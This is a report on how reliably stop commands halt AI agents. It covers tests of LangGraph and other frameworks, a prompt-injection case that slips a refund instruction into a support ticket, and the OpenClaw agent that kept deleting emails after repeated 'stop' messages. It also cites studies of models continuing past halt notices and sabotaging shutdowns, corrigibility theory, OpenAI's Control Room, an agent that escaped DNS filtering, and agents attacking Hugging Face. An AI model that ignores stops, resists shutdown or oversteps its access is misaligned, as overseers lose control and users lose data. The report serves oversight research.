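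A LangGraph pause holds back the rest of the plan but not the round in progress. All 577 effects in the same round as the approval request occurred during the pause. None of the 331 effects on parallel branches in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approved node.

That makes the fault predictable, and a programmer who sets the order of the work in advance can avoid it by putting the approval request in its own round. This is harder when the model chooses the calls, because it may issue several at once. Khan's trees had no places where branches join. The other frameworks, which schedule work differently, were not tested the same way.

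In all 1,000 workflows, the node containing the approval request also ran again from its beginning after the answer, confirming that the node restarts on resuming.

### Tests with live models

How often the fault matters depends on how models group their calls. Khan gave four models three tasks that tend to produce parallel calls, 100 times each, and had LangGraph execute the calls.

| Model | Runs in which the action landed during the pause |
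|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek (deepseek-chat) | 0 of 300 |

The action took effect despite the stop command in 215 of 1,200 runs, and in none of 1,200 runs when every effect went through Khan's gate. It took effect whenever a model issued the critical calls together, so the differences between models come entirely from how they group calls. GPT-4o gave similar results with LlamaIndex (121 of 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300). In a separate scripted test, Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the action always took effect.

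In Khan's test workflow, the approval request is on one branch and the consequential action is on the branch beside it. The 215 leaks show that LangGraph lets a consequential action through if the approval request is attached to a neighbouring call. They don't measure how often an action such as a refund goes ahead despite its own approval request. Many applications would attach the request to the refund itself, so the refund would wait and only a harmless lookup issued with it would go ahead.

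A pair of consequential calls, such as the refund and the cancellation, is more worrying. Khan gave GPT-4o five operations that each need two such actions, for example deploying software and notifying people, and ran each 100 times. The model issued both actions together in all 500 runs. Khan chose these tasks because they contain two independent actions, so the results don't show how common such tasks are.

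Models behaved more cautiously on tasks that Khan hadn't written. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, GPT-4o and Claude made tool calls in 431 turns. They often read several things at once but mostly made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches containing a consequential call included a harmless read. GPT-4o combined two or more changes in 9 of its 52 such batches, and Claude never did. The benchmark's solutions require at least two consequential changes in 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks, so models often have the opportunity to combine changes, even if they seldom take it.

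An attacker can make the dangerous grouping more likely. Khan put an instruction to issue a refund into a customer's support ticket and ran each of four models 100 times. GPT-4o requested the refund together with lookups 95 times, Llama 19 times, Claude 7 times and Gemini 3.5 Flash never. LangGraph carried out all 121 refunds during the pause. The approval request was again on a different branch, so requiring approval for the refund itself might have stopped it.

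Khan also tested whether the gate lets legitimate work through, by running 20 τ-bench shop episodes with it and approving every change immediately. All 20 changes the agent submitted went through, with a typical delay of about a millisecond. Task success differed between the runs with and without the gate in 8 of the 20 episodes, and in three of those the run with the gate did better. Khan attributes the differences to randomness in the models, which is plausible, but 20 episodes are too few to rule out that the gate slightly reduces task success.

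### A workflow engine as an alternative

Instead of adding a gate, a company could rebuild its agent on a durable workflow engine, which records each completed action so that work can continue after a crash. Khan ran the same four kinds of test on Temporal, a well-known engine of this type (server version 1.31.2), with automatic retries turned off.

Temporal prevented the repeated effects. While a workflow was waiting for approval, Khan shut down the program running it and made a new one replay the workflow's full history. The action completed before the wait didn't happen again, because Temporal returned its recorded result.

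The other three problems remained. While one branch waited for approval, an action on another branch took effect. Khan doesn't count this as a broken promise, because Temporal's documentation never implies that one branch's wait pauses the rest. A blocking action finished after the caller had seen the cancellation, unless it sent heartbeats, which are regular signals that let Temporal tell it to stop. An action that overran its deadline took effect after the caller had received the timeout.

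Temporal documents both the heartbeat rule and the behaviour at a deadline, so a programmer can plan for them. But moving an existing agent to such an engine means rewriting how it runs, and Khan's tests suggest the rewrite would solve only the problem of repeated effects. A gate placed in front of Temporal's actions held back the parallel effect and refused it after a rejection.

### Reports from users and replies from developers

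Khan found 13 public reports that directly describe failures of these kinds, on the issue trackers of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. Six concern repeated work after resuming. Two concern cancellation, and one of these describes a LlamaIndex handler that ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. LlamaIndex passed the timeout test, so the test evidently doesn't cover every way of running a handler.

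The other five reports concern several simultaneous approval requests that the framework confuses or handles in the wrong order. None of them mentions an action that took effect while someone was deciding. Khan suggests that people may not notice such an action or may blame the tool. That could be true, but the approval failure still has no confirmed case outside the tests. The reports also can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many runs went well and most of the reports come from the project with the largest public tracker.

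LangGraph's developers have acknowledged part of the problem. One of them opened an issue about the missing support for several pending approvals, and the issue was still open as a possible enhancement in July 2026. By then, developers had merged a partial fix for single approvals and closed three related bugs in January. Several outside developers reproduced another fault Khan had reported, in which a crash at the wrong moment makes LangGraph repeat completed work on some machines but not others.

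### Releases since July

Khan's August follow-up covers newer releases and focuses on resuming. Two faults that had appeared in LangGraph's 1.1 releases were gone in version 1.2.9. Programmers can also mark a function as a task, so that LangGraph saves its result and doesn't repeat the work after an approval, which can prevent the double refund. This safeguard doesn't survive a crash, however. When Khan killed the process, version 1.2.9 repeated work it had already recorded as done.

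The follow-up also found a fault that the earlier tests couldn't show, because it requires more than one process. If a company runs its application on two servers and both receive the supervisor's "allow", LangGraph may carry out the approved action twice, once on each server. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process that resumed the same approval performed the action, and on two separate machines this happened in all ten trials. When the answers arrived one after the other, only the first had an effect. Khan has built an optional check in the shared database that lets one process claim the approval and refuses the others.

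The July study hadn't tested CrewAI for repeated effects. According to its documentation, CrewAI would resume "without re-running completed work", but in version 1.15.2, restoring a checkpoint reran completed methods that had effects. Khan found the same behaviour in every release tested that offered the restore feature, up to late July.

The most recent evidence on cancellation comes from *Airlock*, which compares the documentation and code of releases available in November. In LangGraph 1.2.16, cancelling stops the program running the workflow, but a tool call may already have started. OpenAI's SDK still lets blocking tools finish in version 0.24.0, and CrewAI 1.15.28 still has no cancel command and puts human review after the action. AutoGen, another Microsoft framework, also lets blocking tools finish. The comparison agrees with Khan's explanation of the cancellation failures, but *Airlock*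 doesn't repeat Khan's tests.

They did run tests of their own on a different problem, in which one agent produces faulty data that other agents have begun to use. The controls built into LangGraph and the A2A protocol either contained at most a third of the faults or preserved at most 16% of the healthy work without redoing it. They were comparing these controls with a system they had built, so the numbers need the same caution as Khan's. The tests also measure how precisely a company can target a stop, and a framework could do badly on this even if no action ever took effect after a cancellation.

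### How much the tests establish

Almost all the direct measurements come from Khan, who wrote the tests, defined the failures and built the gate that passes them. *Stop Means Stop* is a preprint, and its full test code is available to reviewers but not yet to the public. Nobody else appears to have published a replication of the six-framework comparison, and the follow-up is also by Khan.

Even so, the framework results are more convincing than a single preprint's would usually be, because they involve no random model behaviour and other sources explain or document several of the mechanisms. LangGraph's own documentation describes the restarted node, the forum reply explains why parallel branches continue, and *Airlock* lists blocking tools that cancellation doesn't stop. A similar failure occurred in unrelated software when Joshi's interrupted command finished after the harness had reported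 it aborted.

The rates with live models are much weaker evidence. Khan wrote the tasks and selected the three that most often produced the fault, and the two models that leaked most, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, date from 2024. A newer model might group more calls to save time or be more careful about changes. The τ-bench results suggest that the approval failure is uncommon in ordinary customer service, but a company can't treat that as a guarantee, especially since a new release could change the model's behavior.

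A company that depends on a stop command should test it with its own tools and the exact version it uses. Joshi recommends replacing the model with a script that can hold a request open, then pressing stop before the request goes out, while the reply is arriving, during an approval request, during a tool call and during the wait before a retry. The retry wait is easy to overlook, and Joshi lists a case in which a harness treats a stop during that wait as an ordinary failure. The tester should then count requests by sequence number, since timestamps can be misleading when events happen close together.

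## Whether a stop can rely on the model to obey

Joshi and Khan could replace the model with a script because they were testing stops that the harness carries out. Other stops depend on the model. When a person types "stop" into a chat with an agent, the harness may detect the word and end the run itself, or it may pass the word to the model like any other message, in which case the run ends only if the model replies without a tool call. The person watching the chat may not know which of the two has happened.

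### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, posted that an agent was deleting her inbox and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that manages email, calendars and other personal tasks. Ahmed (2026) reported the case for Fortune in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, but the press accounts are all based on Yue's own posts and screenshots.

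Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. That condition existed only as text in the conversation. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her explanation that the size of the inbox triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room, and that her instruction was lost in the process.

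In a screenshot described on Simon Willison's blog, Summer Yue wrote "Do not do that" to her OpenClaw agent at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept running commands. It stopped only when she killed all the processes on its host computer. The agent then reported that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails. A model's account of its own actions is weak evidence, and the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them.

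OpenClaw had a stop command that bypassed the model. Commenters told Yue that the program recognises a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Her messages were longer, so the harness probably passed them to the model as conversation. Test version 2026.2.24-beta.1 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that end a run (OpenClaw, 2026). It is unclear whether her case prompted the change.

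The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, has 20 English phrases, including all three that Yue typed. A phrase works only if it is the whole message, presumably because people also use the word "stop" in ordinary instructions. A message such as "stop, that's the wrong inbox" therefore goes to the model, by default with its next request. Users can change a setting so that any new message ends the current run, but they have to know about the setting beforehand.

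Even the right phrase may not end programs that the agent has left running in the background. The documented way to kill these is to ask the agent, so this part of the stop goes through the model again. A button that calls the harness directly and also stops background programs would spare users from guessing which sentences count as commands.

### A halt during a server check

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* measured how often models carry on after a request to stop, which Yue's case can't show. It used the server check described in the first section. The agent had to report on disk space, memory, load and the busiest processes, using read-only commands of its choice.

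Partway through the check, the agent received a halt notice with instructions to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in half of the halted runs and as a message in the conversation in the other half. A control group received no notice.

The main experiment ran GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ten times each for every way of delivering the notice. A follow-up repeated the version that put the notice in a command's output, using GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

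| Experiment | Model | Where the notice appeared | Stopped | Mentioned the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Main | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Message | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Follow-up | GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Follow-up | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the main experiment, the agents ran about 2.5 more commands after the notice, roughly the rest of the check. How the notice arrived made no difference. When it came as a message, the agents tended to finish the work and then mention that someone had asked them to stop. An agent that did this while closing a customer's account would send the email, delete the data and then report the clerk's request to stop.

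Gemini completed the check in all ten control runs, so its result was not a case of finishing early. But the samples are small, so Gemini's true rate of stopping could plausibly be anywhere between 56% and 94%, and GPT-4o-mini's could be as high as 17%.

A model can have good reason to ignore a notice in a command's output. Attackers hide instructions in text that agents read, and a model that obeyed all of them would be easy to hijack. But that risk doesn't explain why the OpenAI models also carried on when the notice came as a message.

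A model that obeys one kind of notice may ignore another. The same paper tested a notice that asks agents to leave before they start work. GPT-4o-mini, which never stopped halfway through a task, left in all 20 runs. Gemini left in only 11 of 20. Other text can also lead a model to disregard the notice. In a smaller test, GPT-4o left in all five runs when given only the task and the notice, but in only one of five when its instructions added that the owner had authorised the check.

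The server check had only about four steps, and the extra commands did no harm. A model might be more careful if the remaining steps included deleting data, or more likely to continue if the task were longer. GPT-4o is also an old model. The paper's last experiment included newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 5, but used a simulated task. The agents stopped by themselves in 28 of 120 runs. Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, and the other five models together stopped in 8 of 100.

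In the same experiment, the harness scanned each tool result for the halt notice and ended the loop when it found one. This worked in all 120 runs, and the harness ended none of the 60 control runs by mistake. The result is not evidence of how the models behave, because they received no further requests once the harness had found the notice. It shows that the same text can be a request or a command, depending on which program acts on it. The scan can stop only its own loop, so a helper agent running elsewhere would continue. It also lets anyone who can write to a tool's output stop the agent.

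Developers could train models to stop more reliably, but training them to finish tasks can work against this. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2025) in which several models subverted a shutdown to finish their task, up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly told to allow it. Theorists have studied where such a conflict could come from and how to remove it, but mostly in idealised agents that choose whatever brings the most reward, so their results apply to language models only by analogy.

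### Learning from interruptions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding the results of its actions. If being stopped reduces its reward, training may teach it to avoid situations where people stop it, even if nobody intended this.

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on the robot, someone has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than the robot earns by sorting, so it learns to stay indoors even though its owners would rather have the boxes brought in.

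Their solution treats an interruption as something imposed on the agent, not as part of its task. For as long as the interruption lasts, another policy replaces the agent's own:

policy followed = θI × interruption policy + (1 − θI) × own policy

Here, I is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, for example because someone has pressed the button. θ is the upper limit on the probability that the interruption takes effect. The interruption policy might make the robot freeze or step back from a cliff.

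A safely interruptible agent eventually acts as if it will never be interrupted again, however often people have stopped it. Formally, for any interruption policy and any rule about when to interrupt, the probability θ that an interruption takes effect can rise towards 1 while the agent's own policy still approaches the best one for the uninterrupted task.

Whether a learning method has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of taking an action in a given situation. After each step, they move the old estimate towards a new target:

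- **Q-learning:** reward + γ × value of the *best* next action
- **Sarsa:** reward + γ × value of the next action *actually taken*

The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose it is close to 1, and someone shuts the robot down just after it goes outside. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there, carrying a box, so it still values going outside at about 1. Sarsa uses the shutdown, which is worth 0, so over many trips its estimate for going outside falls to about 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting. Orseau and Armstrong show that Sarsa can also be made safe with a small change, by using an action that the agent's own policy would have chosen instead of the one imposed on it.

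The proof for Q-learning requires θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, to stay below 1 while the agent learns. If interruptions always took effect in some situation, the agent might never find out what happens beyond it. Some presses of the button therefore do nothing, though this happens less often over time. That may be tolerable in a simulation, but it does not provide a deterministic halt.

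An agent closing accounts usually doesn't update its model during the run. The warning is more relevant to training, because developers often train language models on the actions the models actually took, which is closer to Sarsa. If a stopped run scores badly because it is incomplete, the model may learn to avoid stops. Orseau and Armstrong warn that leaving stopped runs out of the training data is also likely to introduce a bias.

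Safe interruptibility suits pausing an agent better than stopping the whole chain because, by design, the agent doesn't learn from an interruption that anything is wrong with its task. If the clerk blocks the refund and then lets the agent continue, the agent's policy still favours paying the refund, so it may try again. To end the rest of the plan, the harness has to keep the interruption in place permanently.

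### Stop buttons and new helpers

An agent that can plan ahead might interfere with its stop button without ever having experienced a stop. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction. Such an agent must let its programmers change it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to stop it when it changes itself or creates new systems, so it may start another agent only if that agent is corrigible too.

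To see why this is difficult, suppose an agent maximises utility, a number for how good each result is. It receives one utility for doing its task and another for shutting down after someone presses the button. In the illustration below, the task is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can give up 1 unit of the task's value to hide a mistake, which lowers the chance to 20%, or to cause alarm, which raises it to 80%.

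| Utility of shutting down | Expected utility if it does neither | If it hides the mistake | If it causes alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | **7.6** | 3.4 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| 20 | 15 | 11.2 | **17.8** |

An agent that values shutdown too little has an incentive to hide its mistake, while one that values it too much has an incentive to alarm people into pressing the button. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. Making the two outcomes equally valuable removes both incentives in this simple case, but the agent then has no reason to keep the button working or to make its helpers obey it. The researchers found no solution that met all of their requirements.

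One objection is that current agents don't maximise a fixed utility, and that a harness can stop them whatever they prefer. Soares and colleagues partly agree. They say that it is easy to make simple agents shut down, and that the problem begins when an agent can consider disabling the button or deceiving the people who might press it. But the requirement about new systems matters much earlier, because an agent can put work beyond the reach of a stop without intending to evade it, for example by starting a helper on a server that the harness doesn't control.

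Financial Express reports that agents also sabotaged another agent's shutdown in a September 2026 study of 17 models. They did so in 38.3% of multi-agent test runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs, though only in controlled environments.

Corrigibility requires a stop command to halt the whole chain of agents. If the main agent stops at once but a helper it started is still exporting customer data, the requirement hasn't been met. The harness can partly ensure this by refusing to start any helper that it can't later stop.

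### The off-switch game

A designer could make the agent unsure what people want instead of balancing two utilities. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study this in the off-switch game, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Only the human knows U, the action's utility to the human. Switching off has a utility of 0.

If the human is rational, they will allow the action when U is positive and switch the robot off when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, and this is never less than the value of the robot's other options:

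E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the expected value, given what the robot believes. Suppose an agent believes there is a 90% chance that closing an account is right, which would be worth 10, and a 10% chance that it has the wrong customer, which would be worth −50. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. Letting the clerk decide is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the clerk would prevent the mistake. The agent therefore does better by leaving the stop button alone, even without a special reward for doing so.

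The main objection is that people make mistakes. If the clerk gives the wrong answer with probability e, letting the clerk decide is worth 9 − 14e, which is better than acting without asking only if e is below about 36%. If the agent is 99% sure that it has the right customer, the limit falls to about 5%. A very confident agent therefore has little reason to defer, even when it is wrong. Soares and colleagues had already raised the related problem that an agent may be uncertain about what people want and still resist a correction to how it learns this.

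A designer can reply that this confidence is the fault. If the agent keeps realistic doubt about its goal and about how it learns that goal, a stop still gives it useful information. This is sound advice, but nobody can measure a language model's doubt as a single number and check it before each action.

The game involves only one action, so it supports stopping before each consequential step more directly than it supports ending a whole plan. The agent can still learn something about later steps from a stop. If the clerk refuses the refund because it is for the wrong customer, the agent should also become less confident about the email and the deletion, but not if the clerk only dislikes the amount. However, the agent has to guess the clerk's reason, which it wouldn't need to do if the clerk stopped the whole chain.

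### No preference about when to stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length, measured by the time until shutdown. If the run is going to end after step 3, the agent prefers to have done those three steps well. It has no preference between a run that ends after step 3 and one that ends after step 4.

Thornley adds the condition that the agent won't give up utility to make one run length more likely than another. Suppose a run is equally likely to end after step 4 or after an earlier step. If resisting the stop would lose the agent 1 unit of utility, the agent won't resist, even if doing so would raise the chance of reaching step 4 to 90%.

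| | Run ends after step 3 | Run ends after step 4 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't resist | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Resist | 5 | 9 | 8.6 |

An ordinary agent that maximises expected utility resists, because resisting has an expected utility of 8.6 and not resisting has 8. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each run length. Resisting is worse whether the run ends after step 3 or step 4, so the agent doesn't resist. It can still be useful, because it prefers good work to bad work among runs of the same length.

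Critics argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can be led into a loss. It might exchange A for B, because it has no preference between them, and then exchange B for a slightly worse version of A, for the same reason. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule against choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so it would refuse the second exchange. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to choose in roughly the proposed way, but in small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares to collect coins. Whether the pattern would hold in a language model with hundreds of possible tools is a much harder question.

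For the proposal to cover a whole workflow, its designer has to define a trajectory as lasting until everything started for the run has ended. If the trajectory ends when the main agent shuts down, a helper that continues exporting data falls outside the comparison, and the agent has no particular reason to stop it. An agent that won't give up anything to avoid a shutdown also won't give up anything to repair a broken stop button, so the company still has to make sure the button works.

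## How far a stop must reach across machines and companies

In the account closure example so far, the clerk's company has controlled almost everything the stop had to reach, but real agents often run on machines that belong to several firms. Suppose the company runs its harness on a server rented from a cloud operator, and the model runs on the model provider's servers. The export helper belongs to a contractor, which runs it on its own machines with a different provider's model. The chain still includes everything that can act for the run, but the clerk's button directly controls only the company's own software. For the rest, another firm has to act, or the company must have arranged beforehand for its stop to take effect there.

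### Six places to halt an agent

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez lists six sites where somebody can halt a running agent. The third column below shows how each applies to the account closure.

| Site | What a halt there ends | What can go on | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | The harness carries out calls the model has already issued, such as the refund | Model provider |
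| Interfaces to tools and services | Access to a tool | The agent looks for another route, such as account credit in place of a refund | The company using the agent |
| The program's server | The harness | The contractor's helper keeps exporting, and someone may restart the harness elsewhere | The company or its cloud operator |
| The model's servers | The model's answers to requests | The harness keeps running, with its retries and timers | Model provider |
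| The computing hardware | Use of the processors that run the model | The harness, which runs on an ordinary server | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | All computing on the equipment affected | The payment provider completes the refund | Utility or data centre |

Halting the model and halting its servers differ mainly in breadth. A provider can refuse output to a single run or withdraw the model from everyone, but a withdrawal is so broad that it is a poor substitute for the clerk's button. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from all of them and restored access in stages until 1 July. Any agent using one of those models lost it wherever it was in its work.

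Stops at the processor level are mostly still proposals. Export controls govern who can buy advanced chips, but not what the chips do afterwards. One proposed design gives each chip a security module with a licence key that must be renewed periodically. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says he wants real-time kill switches in clusters of AI machines because safety work in software assumes "that you can pull the plug on the hardware". Such a switch might help in an emergency involving a whole data centre, but it is too coarse for stopping one customer's account, since the same processors serve many jobs. Cutting the power is coarser still and may corrupt the logs needed to reconstruct what the agent did.

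The company could stop most of the account closure by acting in two places at once. Its harness stops requesting output from the model, and a gate at the tool interfaces blocks the run's actions. The company can also revoke the key that the contractor's helper uses to read customer records, so the helper can't fetch any more. But the contractor still has the records already exported, and only the contractor can delete them or shut down the helper.

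Railways have a longer history of stops that involve several parties. A passenger may notice the danger first, but the driver has to halt the train and controllers have to account for the trains around it. Rulebooks set out who may act on which signal. Perez found no legal instrument that provides for halting an AI agent at several sites together.

Perez acknowledges that the six sites are not a complete list. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they communicated through a shared repository of software components that OpenAI meant them to read but not modify. Blocking that channel would have made it harder for the agents to coordinate, but each could have carried on alone.

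### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a system that enforces stops where its models run. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects every research job that requests model output, including the agents OpenAI runs for training and evaluation. It halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

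1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code registers with Control Room and receives an ID.
2. The job sends this ID with every request for model output.
3. The inference engine, which runs the model, checks with Control Room that the job still has permission, and only then answers.
4. When a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the ID as stopped.
5. At the next check, Control Room denies permission and the engine refuses the request.

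The ID serves the same purpose as the run identity in Khan's gate. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that one job may use several models on different engines, and that the refusal applies on all of them. OpenAI also requires every research job that involves agents to have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.

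The check sits in the engine because OpenAI doesn't rely on the jobs to stop themselves. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), researchers write and often change the jobs' code, while the engines use a few uniform pieces of code. The engine can therefore force the model's output to stop even if a badly written experiment ignores the command.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache. The engines handle so many requests that OpenAI stores recent permissions instead of looking them up each time, so a stopped job can keep getting output until its stored permission expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. Claude Code's turns are often so short that an agent with a small task could nearly finish before the stop took effect. Under the same rule, the clerk's agent could receive enough output in 35 seconds to send the email and start the deletion.

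The job's program also keeps running after the stop. It can't get more output from the model, but nothing in Control Room prevents it from carrying out a tool call it has already received, repeating a failed one or running a timer. Khan's gate blocks effects but not the model's output, so a company that wants to stop both needs the two kinds of control, with the same run identity in each.

If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engines refuse requests by default. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that this rule covers all research jobs on frontier models and that OpenAI is still extending it to other research jobs. A Control Room failure might therefore leave some less sensitive work running.

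OpenAI's customers can't use Control Room for their own agents. The company runs its public products on separate infrastructure, where it says it can already take down a model deployment, a much broader step than ending one job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how many jobs Control Room has stopped or how many of those stops were false alarms. The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI itself.

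Control Room's stopping time is measured from when it receives the order, and an incident in September suggests that the delay before the order can be far longer. An agent in training found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, and used it to query an outside chatbot. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began to look at it three minutes later. But the automatic stop that OpenAI expected didn't happen, and staff were confused about whether to stop the run. Someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later. Control Room might have fixed the automatic stop, but it couldn't have settled the staff's confusion. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explicitly connect Control Room to the failed stop.

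Stopping agents by job ID also requires knowing which jobs to stop. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused every frontier-model run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. The pause disrupted research, but it didn't require a list of the agents involved.

### Switches in a commercial product

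Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike have also developed kill switches, according to *OpenAI's new kill switch can stop 'rogue' AI models in 35 seconds* in The Indian Express. Such products can differ considerably in what the switch covers.

ServiceNow, which makes software for running business workflows, offers administrators several switches. One is a "table-level kill switch" for the execution plans its agents are carrying out. Another deactivates the trigger that starts an agent, so that it doesn't fire again while someone investigates. A status toggle prevents new executions, and a central console called AI Control Tower can pause or disable an agent.

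ServiceNow describes its status toggle as a way to prevent new executions and has a separate control for plans in progress, so an administrator who uses only the toggle may think the agent has stopped while a plan is still running. With the account-closing agent, the administrator would want to end the current plan first and then deactivate the trigger. Control Room needs only one order, but it controls only the supply of model output, so a timer in the job's own program can still go off. ServiceNow's controls reach the trigger and the plan, but presumably only for agents on its own platform. Neither design would reach the contractor's helper.

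### Stopping somebody else's agent

A company can block an agent's requests to its systems without being able to stop the agent. In July, Hugging Face detected and shut out the intruders without knowing who was running them, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. Until someone identifies the agent's owner, the victim has nobody to ask for a full stop.

The legal right to block an agent isn't entirely settled either. In 2000, after eBay had failed to block another company's crawler by technical means, a US court ordered that company to keep its crawler off eBay's site. LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that collected data from its pages, took more than five years. LinkedIn eventually won on its contract terms and a settlement, but no court recognised a general right to exclude crawlers. Perez expects disputes over blocking AI agents to start from cases like these.

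A stop that crosses company boundaries also needs proof of who sent it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If the contractor's helper obeyed any message that claimed to come from the clerk's company, a prankster or a competitor could halt its work. If it ignored all such messages, the clerk would have to phone someone at the contractor while the export continued. The two companies can avoid both problems by agreeing in advance on a stop message that the contractor can verify and a reply that confirms what has ended.

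### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez also studied how often anything stops an AI system that is causing harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. After using 80 of them to develop classification rules, Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classify the other 1,400 independently. Perez settled their disagreements under a fixed procedure and personally decided contested cases involving agents or physical harm. AI was only incidental to the harm in 187 incidents, which left 1,213.

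Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these cases, about 80%. An institution stopped it in most of the other 241. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58 and courts in 41, and a platform or cloud provider cut off the system in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system worked in only 32.

The classification also recorded what was missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop could have existed but didn't, and in 506 of those the gap was legal or institutional: nobody had clear authority to order a stop. But among systems that acted with little supervision, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

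These results concern institutions and provide little evidence about stop commands. Many of the incidents involved deepfakes or biased risk scores, where there was no run to end. The 80% figure also doesn't estimate how often a stop fails, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to be reported. The rules were also strict about timing, so a security robot that ran into a child in a shopping mall counts as never stopped, although the mall took its robots out of service within days. Of the 30 poorly supervised systems that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots, and only 6 were software agents, which is too few to conclude anything about agents that close accounts.

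The classification is also more reliable for some questions than for others. The two models' answers matched in about 80% of the retained incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. Some of these matches are due to chance, because "no stop" is such a common answer. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Both models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 difficult or high-stakes cases on which they agreed and changed 5.

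The finding that authority is missing more often than technology depends partly on one classification rule. Harms from AI-generated content on online platforms, such as deepfakes, were counted as legal gaps, even though reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible according to the same set of rules. Giving that limitation more weight would move many cases to the technical gaps. The 80% figure is more robust, because settling the doubtful cases the other way would raise it to about 86%.

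### Seven binding laws

The same article surveys forty instruments that govern AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. The count covers enacted laws, including some provisions that don't apply yet.

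The figure of seven out of forty looks worse than it is because the forty include thirteen US state laws on companion chatbots, which Perez counts separately. Without them, the figure would be 7 of 27. The forty also include voluntary standards and company policies, which have no legal force. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute to count in July 2026.

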